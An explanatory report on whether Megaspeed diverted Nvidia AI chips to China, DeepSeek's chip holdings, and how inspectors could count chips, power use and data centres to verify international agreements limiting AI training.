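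Megaspeed denied wrongdoing. It said in a statement on 23 December 2025 that "multiple on-site inspections and reviews" by Nvidia, the US export-control agency BIS and Malaysia's trade ministry had found no evidence of illicit transfers, according to The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed’s unit*. The ministry later contradicted part of this, saying that its visits were routine monitoring and that it had never cleared the company, as The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* reports.

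The gap could also be smaller than it looks. If Megaspeed moved a server from Malaysia to Indonesia, both countries' customs records could list it as an import. Another batch of Blackwells arrived in November 2025, too late for the summer's visitors to see. Neither explanation is likely to account for tens of thousands of chips, since most of the Blackwells had been in the region for more than six months.

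The early arrival has its own innocent explanation. The Biden administration had drafted a rule to cap the computing power American companies could export to much of the world, including Southeast Asia (Fortune (2025)). The rule was due to take effect in May 2025, but the Trump administration dropped it that month. Megaspeed must have ordered most of its Blackwells while the rule was still planned, so it had reason to buy them before it had anywhere to put them.

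### Three explanations

Megaspeed may have diverted the missing chips to China, or installed them outside China and rented them lawfully to Chinese customers. Or it may have been storing them in boxes until a data centre was ready. It could also have done some of each.

The halls would be nearly empty whether the other Blackwells had been diverted or were being installed slowly, so the few thousand that Nvidia saw do little to show which happened (the likelihood ratio is close to 1). The observation does count against the idea that Megaspeed was already renting out most of its Blackwells, unless they were in halls that Nvidia did not visit.

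Other observations would do better:

| Observation | Diversion | Lawful rental | Slow installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count of serial numbers at all sites and warehouses | Well below imports | Matches imports | Matches imports |
| Electricity use at the data centres | Too low for the chips imported | High and steady | Low, then rising |
| Boxed stock a year later | Small | Small | Much smaller than before |

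A full count by serial number is the most useful check, because it separates diversion from the two lawful explanations, rental and slow installation. An inspector who only counts boxes can't tell whether the chips are the ones Megaspeed imported. Once the count has ruled out diversion, an electricity bill can separate rental from slow installation, since uninstalled chips draw no power.

In November 2026 Megaspeed said that it had hired an American law firm to make a comprehensive inventory of its chips. An inventory is the right step, but a firm paid by Megaspeed is a weaker check than a government inspector. The company did not disclose how many chips it owned or what BIS had examined, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

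### Contracts that fit the purchases

On 1 December 2026 Reuters reported on internal Megaspeed records of 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth $13.3 billion in total. The report, which AsiaOne carried as *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), is the first detailed account of who wanted the computing power. The largest customer it describes is Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba.

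A companion list, The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), has enough detail for a rough estimate of the declared need. In March 2025 the records show refundable deposits from Apex of $2.12 billion for 615 systems and $1.52 billion for 440. Both work out at about $3.45 million a system. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, agreed to pay about $3.2 million each for 249 units with GB300 chips, a Blackwell model. Prices like these suggest full racks, which hold 72 chips. On that assumption,

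> (615 + 440) × 72 ≈ 76,000 chips.

If the 440 systems were part of the 615, the total falls to about 44,000. Dividing the 68,000 imported Blackwells by Apex's orders gives an excess ratio between 0.9 and 1.5. This range is approximate because Megaspeed had other customers and may have imported more than 68,000, but it is far below the ratio of 39 that discredited Iraq's story about its hospitals. Megaspeed's purchases, which looked odd for a company founded in 2023, roughly match what one very large customer had ordered.

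Two other entries seem to pair a purchase with a rental. Speedmatrix ordered 2,248 servers with H200 chips for $547 million, and Apex made a $445 million agreement for 2,248 "computing modules". A supplementary agreement, listed at $1.1 billion, adds 44,820 petaflops of computing capacity (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second). Speedmatrix also ordered 249 GB300 units, and the added capacity works out to exactly 180 petaflops per unit, the rated speed of a 72-chip GB300 rack in 16-bit arithmetic. These matches don't prove that the machines are the same, but it is unlikely that both are coincidences.

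The matches also show why $13.3 billion is a poor measure of how many chips Megaspeed had. If the 249 racks appear once when Speedmatrix buys them and again when a customer rents them, adding the entries counts them twice. The total also includes loans, deposits, amendments and transfers between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries. Dividing the total by the price of a chip would give a number several times too high.

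The records make a large surplus less likely, but they don't establish where the chips are. They do not show hardware reaching China, identify the end users or show whether Chinese companies used the chips remotely, and Reuters could not confirm which deals went through. A customer that had paid for computing power in Malaysia would have reason to complain if the machines never started up, so complaints or refunds from Apex would be informative. The records include one deposit refund, of $50 million, but it is small beside deposits of $3.6 billion and could have an ordinary commercial cause.

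### Was there anywhere to plug them in?

The capacity method gives some support to slow installation as an explanation. An H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts with cooling, so 136,000 of them would need about 190 megawatts. The real requirement would be higher because Blackwells draw more power.

Megaspeed's records list a May 2025 agreement for 96 megawatts at a Malaysian data centre. Even if all of it was available at once, it could run only about 69,000 H100s, or fewer Blackwells. A proposed deal for another 100 megawatts was not due for delivery until 2026. Reuters gives the price but not the power capacity of several other leases, so Megaspeed's full capacity is unknown. But a company in this position could easily have had tens of thousands of chips waiting for power at the end of 2025.

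Waiting was expensive, though. The Blackwells were more than half the chips and newer than the rest, so they probably cost at least $2.3 billion of the $4.6 billion. If a chip loses its value evenly over five years, leaving it unused for six months wastes a tenth of its price, or about $230 million across the Blackwells. A company might accept that loss to buy before an export rule took effect, but it would normally hurry to find power for the chips.

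Megaspeed then lost some of the power it had planned to use. In February 2026 Bridge Data Centres, owned by the investment firm Bain Capital, told its lenders that it had reassigned all 68.4 megawatts earmarked for Megaspeed to another cloud company, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026). That was enough to run almost 49,000 H100s. If the missing Blackwells were in warehouses, many should therefore have stayed there longer, and an inspector could still have counted them in the spring. If the warehouses had emptied without new halls opening elsewhere, slow installation would be very hard to believe as the explanation for the missing chips.

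At least one other neocloud (a specialist company that rents out AI chips) besides Megaspeed has had a large gap between chips ordered and chips running. *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (w.media, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Aolani Cloud planned to install $2.5 billion of Blackwell hardware for ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, when it was operating only about $100 million of hardware. The report describes the planned purchase as a way for ByteDance to work within US export rules.

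### A rack in Shanghai

The best evidence that chips like these reached China comes from loan documents. In November 2026 Bloomberg found that a company had pledged a GB300 rack at a Shanghai data centre as collateral for a loan. The filing gave the rack's serial number, which a public warranty database linked to the manufacturer Gigabyte. The Straits Times published the investigation as *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*.

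The site has several links to Megaspeed. The borrower calls itself one of Megaspeed's service providers, and Megaspeed's founder has ties to companies that invested in the project. In 2024 Megaspeed showed investors a picture of the site to illustrate what it called its largest data centre, without naming the country. But Bloomberg had no evidence that Megaspeed had sent Nvidia hardware there.

Gigabyte then traced the rack to a Malaysian customer, which it did not name. It said it had shipped the rack legally as a sample in late 2025, under an agreement not to resell it to restricted destinations, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). Diversion becomes much more likely if the customer was a Megaspeed affiliate, but if it was an unrelated company, the rack is evidence of a leak in Malaysia and not of where Megaspeed's chips went.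 Megaspeed's largest listed purchases came from Aivres, a Californian server maker with ownership links to the blacklisted Chinese company Inspur, so the Gigabyte rack is not obviously one of Megaspeed's.

Customs records also show an $11 million air shipment from Malaysia in May 2025 to another company at the Shanghai site. The unit price was $264,108, which Bloomberg notes is within the range for servers with Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H200. Megaspeed's own records list such servers at about $244,000. Again, the price makes it more likely that the shipment contained restricted chips, but it does not identify the sender.

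All these quantities are small. One rack holds 72 chips, about 0.1 percent of the Blackwells that Megaspeed imported, and $11 million would buy about 42 servers. The loan documents cover only hardware used as collateral, so the site may hold many more. Local media describe it as designed for up to 800,000 servers, and Bloomberg found that the planned computing power per unit of electricity would be extremely difficult to achieve with Chinese chips. These plans suggest that the builders wanted non-Chinese chips, but they don't show whether the builders got them or who supplied them.

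### What the authorities have and have not found

No court has ruled on whether Megaspeed diverted chips. The US Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean officers the following month. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The two departments announced no charges against the company in their joint statement of November 2026, according to *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) from the law guide The Legal 500.

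Singapore is investigating Megaspeed and six people. Its police want to know whether servers declared as going to Malaysia went on to another destination, according to CNA's *Malaysia says probing Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion*. Malaysia's trade ministry and customs department are checking whether Speedmatrix re-exported what it brought in. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said that there was no evidence of Megaspeed's hardware leaving Malaysia. That offers limited reassurance, because companies did not need a permit to re-export American AI chips until July 2025, when most of the Blackwells had already arrived, so there are no permit records to check for the period before then.

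On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six related companies, including Apex and Speedmatrix, on its Entity List. Suppliers now need a licence to send them controlled American goods, and officials will refuse applications by default (Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026)). Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips (statement quoted in Reuters's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026)).

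The department's stated reason was a "significant risk" of Megaspeed "being or becoming involved" in diversion, according to Mint's *Banned Nvidia chips surface in China despite Trump’s ‘2–3 year’ wait remark*. A listing based on risk can be reasonable even if all 136,000 chips are found in a warehouse, so it should not count as extra evidence that any are missing.

Washington has also changed the rule that made lawful rental possible. Since November 2026, suppliers have needed a licence if they know that a data centre will provide large amounts of computing capacity to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 H100s. Exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries now need licences generally,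 with an exemption for American companies. A neocloud that wants tens of thousands of chips for a Chinese customer will have to declare that need before it buys, so an official can compare it with the order. Nobody was required to collect that figure when Megaspeed made its purchases.

### Warnings the sellers already had

In May 2025, the month when Commerce asked for Nvidia's records, BIS published its warning signs for sellers of AI chips. Several of them fit Megaspeed. The company did not exist before October 2022, so it had received no advanced chips by then, and its imports later rose extremely fast. Its former parent was Chinese, and BIS advises sellers to look into a new customer's ownership and date of incorporation. American officials also noticed that Megaspeed's imports did not match the capacity of the data centres it had disclosed.

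An honest neocloud would also show most of these signs, because neoclouds that grow do so very quickly and often order chips before their buildings are finished. BIS presents the signs as reasons to make further inquiries, and they justify little more than that.

Nvidia was also late to act. It gave Megaspeed partner status within four days of the company's creation, when there was no purchasing history to examine, and did not put it on an internal "no sell" list until June 2025. Megaspeed's records show that the $804 million order for 249 GB300 units from Aivres came the following month. Nvidia sells most of its data-centre chips through other companies, so its own refusal to sell was not enough to stop the supply. It now says it does not plan to sell to Aivres.

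### The Supermicro charges and the scale of smuggling

US prosecutors have brought charges in a case involving Supermicro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. They allege a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of servers to China. The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) reports that one in every 20 dollars Supermicro earned in 2024 and 2025 came from a front company that allegedly worked with a Supermicro executive.

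A customer that provides 5 percent of a large manufacturer's revenue is easy to see in the accounts. But $2.5 billion is also the reported value of the chips that Aolani planned to install for ByteDance in Malaysia, and Megaspeed imported nearly twice that. Prosecutors call the Supermicro purchase smuggling, the press describes Aolani's as lawful rental, and Megaspeed's is unresolved, so nobody could have classified them by size. The Supermicro case and the criminal cases in Singapore both depend on where the servers went and what people said about the end user. The Singapore charges concern 917 servers that may contain restricted Nvidia chips.

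Estimates of total smuggling vary widely. The Financial Times concluded from sales contracts, company filings and interviews that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips reached China in three months of 2025. According to PC Gamer's summary, *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion*, a unit the size of a large suitcase typically cost $489,000. At that price, $1 billion would buy about 2,000 units, or some 16,000 chips if each held eight. The Commerce and Justice departments say they have charged 17 people in six investigations with smuggling chips worth billions of dollars in total.

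Nvidia calls the diversion insignificant. In Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, a spokesperson puts it at "less than one half of one percent in recent court cases". Court cases include only the smuggling that investigators have caught, so the figure is closer to a minimum than an estimate. Nvidia also says tens of millions of its chips are in service in approved countries. Half a percent of 20 million is 100,000 chips, which is nearly three quarters of everything Megaspeed imported and enough for a very large computing project.

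### How many chips did DeepSeek have?

The dispute over DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, turned on a comparison between the chips a company said it had used and the chips outsiders thought it owned. In December 2024 DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model stated that it had trained the model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours:

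> 2,788,000 chip-hours ÷ 2,048 chips ≈ 1,361 hours, or 57 days.

The following month SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips. That is 24 times the number in the technical report, and some readers took the difference as a sign that DeepSeek was hiding a banned stockpile. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that the company had evaded US controls, and officials investigated whether it had obtained chips through third parties in Singapore, as Fortune reported.

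A ratio of 24 is misleading here because 2,048 was the number of chips DeepSeek used for one training run, not its declared need. According to the technical report, the cost figure left out earlier research and experiments, and an AI company also needs chips to answer users' questions and develop its next model. Counting only that run is like counting only the rounds that American border agents fire on duty. A company with 50,000 chips could truthfully report that it had trained one model on 2,048 of them.

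The kinds of chip are more informative than the total. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, and that most of the rest were H20s, a slower model. Nvidia could legally sell H800s to China until late 2023 and H20s until April 2025 (NBC Los Angeles, *Nvidia says it follows export laws 'to the letter'*). Only the H100s were banned from the start. On these figures, the allegation concerns about a fifth of the stock, and DeepSeek has not confirmed that share. To test the allegation, an investigator would need to find H100s in DeepSeek's possession or trace a sale of them to the company. Better estimates of how much computing V3 required would not help, because DeepSeek could have trained it on legal chips whether or not it also had illegal ones.

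### Fifty-six chips

A quantity test cannot detect a buyer who wants very few chips. C4ADS, a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, found Chinese universities buying restricted chips in small numbers, 56 in all. At 1.4 kilowatts each, all 56 would need about 78 kilowatts. BIS advises extra scrutiny at 10 megawatts, nearly 130 times as much.

Missing purchases this small matters little if the concern is training a large general-purpose model, because DeepSeek's V3 would have taken almost six years to train on 56 H800s. But 56 chips could be enough for a university to run engineering simulations or train a small model for a military sponsor. If a laboratory asked for eight chips because its project required eight, its excess ratio would be exactly 1, but the seller would still have needed a licence.

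## Could counting chips reveal a state's hidden computing programme?

A government secretly training a powerful AI model would need a great many AI chips, which very few companies can make. Koopmanschap and Barten note in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors. Three companies make the fast memory that AI chips use, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

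Because chip production is so concentrated, inspectors could try to account for the world's supply. This would be hopeless for fertiliser or rifles, which factories all over the world produce. If inspectors knew how many chips had left the factories and could find all but a million of them, nobody could be hiding more than a million. Nuclear inspectors use the same calculation, called a material balance, but here it would apply to the whole world.

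Researchers have proposed several international agreements to limit AI development, and most rely on counting chips. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include a register of chip locations and six would track chips from production. No states have signed such an agreement, so claims about how well one would work are estimates.

### Checking the data centres that inspectors know about

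Inspectors could begin with the data centres they know about, which Baker and colleagues would require to account for what their chips did.

Suppose a company tells inspectors that it used $1 billion worth of computing for weather simulation. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains the group's estimates of who owns AI chips, assumes that an H100 chip rents for about $2 an hour. At that price, $1 billion buys 500 million chip-hours, or about 57,000 chips running for a year.

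Power meters or devices that record traffic between chips could show whether the chips were busy for that long. Inspectors could also rerun a random sample of the simulations on computers they trust, to see whether the results match and how long the work takes. If the reruns imply that all the simulations needed 100 million chip-hours, the excess ratio is 5 and 400 million chip-hours are unaccounted for. That would be enough to train DeepSeek's V3 model more than 140 times.

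A rerun can't show whether anyone wanted $1 billion of weather forecasts, so inspectors would also have to ask who paid for them and what national weather services spend. But whether the forecasts were wanted matters less for an agreement that limits AI training than the equivalent question did for Iraq's growth media. If the chips simulated the weather for 500 million hours, they were not training a forbidden model during those hours, even if the forecasts were pointless. Measuring what chips do is therefore better than judging how many the owner needs, if inspectors can get close enough to measure it.

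Counting chips may not be enough to reveal a hidden computing programme. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a similar method, in which a data centre logs its work to show that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. Checking the log by rerunning the work requires a data centre that both sides trust with their secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". They also doubt that inspectors could reliably tell one kind of work from another by power use alone if a state were trying to mislead them.

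Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent sources of evidence. Three are technical: security features built into the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. They think each could eventually verify compliance without the others, but they expect that states could evade the technical methods until researchers solve several open problems. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner, although nobody knows how many people would talk. Both would also help find hidden sites, whereas inspectors can attach power meters only to data centres they already know about.

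### Where the remaining million comes from

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how many chips could be in places that inspectors don't know about. They start with 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which researchers have traced 15.7 million to an owner. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million went to buyers in China and 3.4 million to other owners, including smaller companies whose names are known. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this remainder too, leaving "on the order of a million chips unaccounted for". This last reduction is their judgement, and they do not list which chips investigators could trace.

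These figures are labelled as chips, but they are almost certainly H100-equivalents. They come from Epoch AI, whose *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts all the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the figure for an H100, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3. It counts roughly 100,000 Nvidia Blackwells at a Texas data centre as 250,000 H100-equivalents. A shortfall of one million H100-equivalents could therefore mean a million missing H100s or 400,000 missing Blackwells, and inspectors would need to know which before they started counting.

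The right unit for counting chips also depends on what they are used for. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (ixbt.com, a Russian technology site, November 2026) describes an Epoch AI index that rates chips by how many requests from AI agents they can serve at once. On that index, a GB300 is worth eight H200s, a far bigger advantage than it has in 8-bit operations. An agreement that limited how many AI agents a state could run, but used H100-equivalents to enforce the limit, would underestimate the newest chips' capacity to run agents.

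For most owners, "traced to an owner" means that Epoch AI has taken a manufacturer's revenue, estimated how many chips it represents, and divided them among customers. Nvidia has said, for example, that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue, and financial analysts have estimated each one's share. The evidence is better for a few companies, such as CoreWeave, a large cloud company that has disclosed how many chips it had installed and how much power they used. But Epoch AI knows of no full breakdown for roughly a quarter of Nvidia's computing power.

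Knowing who owns the chips doesn't reveal where they are, either. Epoch AI had located only 15 percent of the 20.2 million, or about 3 million, in specific buildings, though it was looking only for large sites. The other 17 million may mostly be in ordinary commercial data centres, but nobody has published a list of where they are.

The estimated limit of a million therefore applies only to a state that has to build its programme from chips whose owners are unknown. Five American companies own 71 percent of the world total, according to Epoch AI. Inspectors checking the United States could know that Google owned a chip without knowing whether it was in a declared building or whether the government was using it. Inspectors checking China would also have to count the 1.1 million chips that its companies are known to have bought.

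Even for that state, the limit is high. The two Colossus data centres of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had about 550,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. OpenAI used about 1.7 million across all its sites. A correct count would therefore rule out a secret project the size of OpenAI, but not one nearly twice the size of Colossus.

The missing million is not evidence that such a project exists. Start-ups, universities and small cloud companies buy chips without announcing it, and smugglers account for many more. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90 percent confidence that smugglers had taken between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025. Smuggling on that scale could account for the entire remainder. As with the growth media that Iraq may have burned in 1991, inspectors should expect a remainder whether or not a secret project exists,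 so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

Inspectors who counted only working chips would find a much larger gap. Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold were running at the end of 2025. The rest were presumably in transit, being built into servers or waiting for power. Such delays are also one of the innocent explanations for Megaspeed's missing Blackwells.

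### What a 5 percent error hides

If the estimate of total production is wrong by 5 percent, the error is

> 5% × 20.2 million ≈ 1 million H100-equivalents,

which is as large as the whole unexplained remainder, and ten times a cluster of 100,000. (A cluster is a group of chips connected to work on the same task.)

Suppose the standard error is 5 percent, and inspectors raise an alarm when the balance is more than two standard errors from zero. Hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would increase the chance of an alarm only from about 4.6 to 4.7 percent, so an alarm would be almost worthless as evidence of a cluster that size.

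Inspectors would need a standard error of about 0.25 percent for a discrepancy of 100,000 chips to equal two standard errors. The IAEA expects about 0.2 percent at a uranium enrichment plant, where its inspectors can take measurements, but Epoch AI estimates chip numbers from company accounts and press reports.

In April 2026 Epoch AI found a mistake of this size in its own count. It had failed to subtract some of Oracle's Nvidia chips from "Other", the category where an analyst would look for a hidden programme. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) says the mistake had inflated both that category and the world total by around 1 million H100-equivalents, or about 5 percent.

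Some revisions to estimates for individual chips have been larger in percentage terms. In March 2026 Epoch AI cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million, after Amazon disclosed more about its volumes. Two months earlier it had raised its estimate of the computing power of Google's chips by 36 percent (Epoch AI's *Changelog*, 2026). Most of the 90 percent intervals in *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI's database of production estimates, span a factor of about two. The world total is probably more accurate, because independent errors partly cancel when the estimates are added together. An error in an assumption that affects many of the estimates, such as the price of Nvidia's chips, would not cancel.

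If the percentage error stays constant, the number of chips that could go uncounted also grows every year. According to the ixbt.com report, total 8-bit capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. At that rate, the 20 million chips at the end of 2025 would have grown to about 32 million by the middle of 2026, and 5 percent of that is 1.6 million. The number of chips needed to train a dangerous model does not rise with the world total, and may fall as training methods improve.

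There is a good case for getting the manufacturers' own records, because a register that followed each chip by serial number from the factory could in principle have almost no error. But the register would work much better for future chips than for the millions already sold, whose records are scattered among server makers, distributors and resellers in many countries.

### Watching chips or watching buildings

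Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres. They argue that hidden buildings may be hard to find, and that better ways of splitting up training will let several data centres work as one. A state with 20,000 chips spread across four sites might train the same model as a state with all of them at one site. Chips are also closer to what an agreement would restrict, and their supply chain has only a few companies to monitor.

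Tracking could begin with states declaring their chips and inspectors visiting each data centre to count them and install cameras to check that none left. Later, servers in known places could check the location of new chips by sending them signals and timing the replies. No signal travels faster than light, so if a reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sends a signal, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. This would expose less about the site than an inspection, but it would require chips that are much harder to tamper with than today's.

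Koopmanschap and Barten put more weight on looking for buildings, although they also consider it the hardest task. Even if a register covered every new chip, inspectors would still have to find the undeclared ones that existed when the agreement began. Satellites are useful for this because they can observe a country without its government's permission. Six of the eight proposals include satellite surveillance and five include monitoring of electricity use, but two have no measure for finding hidden sites. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a less robust supplement to their six main methods.

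A data centre is recognisable from above by its cooling equipment, which is less distinctive at smaller sites. The following table is based on Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis. Its data centre counts come from a 2023 study by Pilz and Heim and may be too low.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling | Data centres at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual on a building this small | 335 to 1,325 |
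| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | No direct estimate, at most about 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 |

The 10-megawatt limit for satellites comes from a single test of an automatic classifier, which recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Four sites are too few to establish a limit, and an intelligence agency with better images may be able to detect smaller ones.

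The amount of computing a megawatt can support also depends on the chip. Ten megawatts can run about 7,000 H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each. A B200, one of the Blackwell chips, needs about 2.3 kilowatts on Epoch AI's figures, with the same allowance for cooling. If each B200 is worth 2.5 H100s, the same 10 megawatts could support nearly 11,000 H100-equivalents. As chips become more efficient, more computing will fit into buildings that satellites can't pick out.

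Electricity records have a similar limit. AI data centres draw a high, steady load day and night, and a utility will notice a customer using 10 megawatts. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also use power this way, and the United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines. A hidden site drawing 0.1 megawatts could be any of a huge number of ordinary commercial customers. Inspectors would also need the utility's cooperation, which a state hiding a programme might block.

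Deliberate concealment makes sites of every size harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten do not think that inspectors could rule out even a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

The size of site that inspectors need to find depends on what the agreement forbids. Four of the eight proposals set a maximum for the total number of calculations used to train a model. One chooses 10²⁴, one chooses 10²⁵, and two choose 10²⁷. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ calculations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, and in practice training might use 40 percent of that. Reaching 10²⁴ would then take

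> 10²⁴ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 3,600) ≈ 690,000 chip-hours.

| Training limit | H100s to reach it in a month | H100s to reach it in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 1,000 | 80 |
| 10²⁵ | 10,000 | 800 |
| 10²⁷ | 1,000,000 | 80,000 |

A state would need 80,000 H100s for a year to reach the highest limit, and satellites have a good chance of spotting a site that large if it isn't hidden. But the state could reach the lowest limit, 10²⁴ operations, in a month with 1,000 chips, in a building that looks much like a supermarket from above. On this calculation, DeepSeek's V3 took about four times what the lowest limit would allow, at 2.8 million chip-hours. Tracking individual chips is the only one of these methods with much chance of enforcing a limit that low. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which proposes that limit, would therefore move AI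 chips into monitored facilities and begin monitoring at the equivalent of 16 H100s.

Even that would depend on unfinished technology and a great deal of political agreement. Scher and Thiergart say physical inspections could begin immediately, but most of the other methods they review need years of research. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only whether the methods are technically feasible, not whether any government would accept foreign inspectors in its data centres.

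### Chips that a world count misses

A production count is most reliable when the manufacturers are outside the state under suspicion. UNSCOM trusted a British supplier's sales records over Iraq's paperwork for this reason. But China increasingly makes its own AI chips. In 2024 Huawei reportedly produced 200,000 Ascend 910B chips, while Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that by April 2026 Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of new AI computing power, at least by rated performance.

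If China joined an agreement, inspectors would need access to its factories as well as TSMC's. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for the most advanced chips is infeasible for now because it would have to be so large and complex. Under the regime they describe, production would stop at any factory inspectors could not track. Without access to Chinese factories, inspectors would have to estimate China's output from outside, and an error of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be as large as the cluster they were trying to find.

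Old chips can make a count too low or too high. Epoch AI's figures leave out chips sold before 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for other designers, and they don't subtract chips that owners have since scrapped. Epoch AI expects both effects to be small, because most of the world's computing power is less than two years old. That is reasonable for an estimate of the world total, but an error of just 1 percent in a count of 20 million would be 200,000 chips, enough for two large clusters. An agreement that relied on counting chips would therefore also need disposal records.

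Rented computing creates a different problem, because inspectors could count every chip without learning who was using it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, so OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the world's largest users of AI computing, are counted as owning very little. A state could likewise have few chips on its territory and run a large programme on chips rented abroad. Inspectors could discover this only by checking what known data centres were doing and for whom. Outside researchers have far less information than that, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates use for only five AI developers.

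Analysts at ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, have tried to compare China's total supply of computing with its need. One added up chip shipments, smuggling, domestic production and rented foreign computing, and estimated that China had about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, another estimated that China's chatbots, recommendation systems, surveillance and model training would require 2.8 million. Neither analyst knew the other's figure until both had finished.

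On these numbers, China's excess ratio is almost exactly 1, but this does not rule out a hidden programme. The work that the second analyst identified needs only about 558,000 H100-equivalents. The analyst reaches an estimate of 2.8 million by assuming that 20 percent of the country's chips are operating at any moment, with the rest in reserve, in transit, between jobs or not yet connected. The analyst considers anything from 10 to 30 percent plausible, which would put the need between 1.9 and 5.6 million and the excess ratio between about 1.5 and 0.5. With no allowance for idle chips, the ratio would be nearly 5. The calculation counts about 2.2 million H100-equivalents as idle, and the result would be the same if a secret programme were using half of them.

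## Why do buyers with nothing to hide acquire more than they need?

A surplus is weaker evidence of a hidden programme when more honest buyers also have a surplus. Suppose that in a given year 80 percent of buyers with a hidden programme acquire more than three times their declared need, and 10 percent of honest buyers do too. A surplus that large then has a likelihood ratio of 8. If a shortage leads half of honest buyers to acquire that much, the ratio drops to 1.6, even though the share of buyers with hidden programmes who do so is still 80 percent.

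Those percentages are invented, but the ordinary causes of surplus are common. Most leave traces an inspector can look for.

### Buying before a ban

A buyer who expects to lose a supplier will buy early. According to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank that favours tighter chip controls, a US plan to restrict exports of high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory that AI chips use) leaked almost six months before the controls arrived in December 2024. The Chinese company Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's supply.

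If Huawei also used memory at its normal rate during those months, it bought 18 months' supply in six, an excess ratio of 3. If it then bought nothing for a year, its purchases over the 18 months equalled its need. Early buying should therefore show up as a spike in purchases that starts when the news gets out, followed by a lull in which the stock shrinks month by month.

A spike in purchases before a deadline doesn't show that a buyer has nothing to hide, because a hidden programme faces the same deadline. Tracking where the stock goes is more useful. Huawei's memory should reappear in the AI chips it sells, and if sales account for only half of that memory, early buying explains only half the surplus.

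The same think tank treated another large order as a warning sign. In early 2025 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about 1.3 million of Nvidia's H20 chips for more than $16 billion, when China had only about a million. American rules barred the use of H20s in a supercomputer above a certain performance, which the Institute for Progress put at roughly 2,700 chips. To stay within the rule, the buyers would have needed

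> 1,300,000 ÷ 2,700 ≈ 480 separate data centres.

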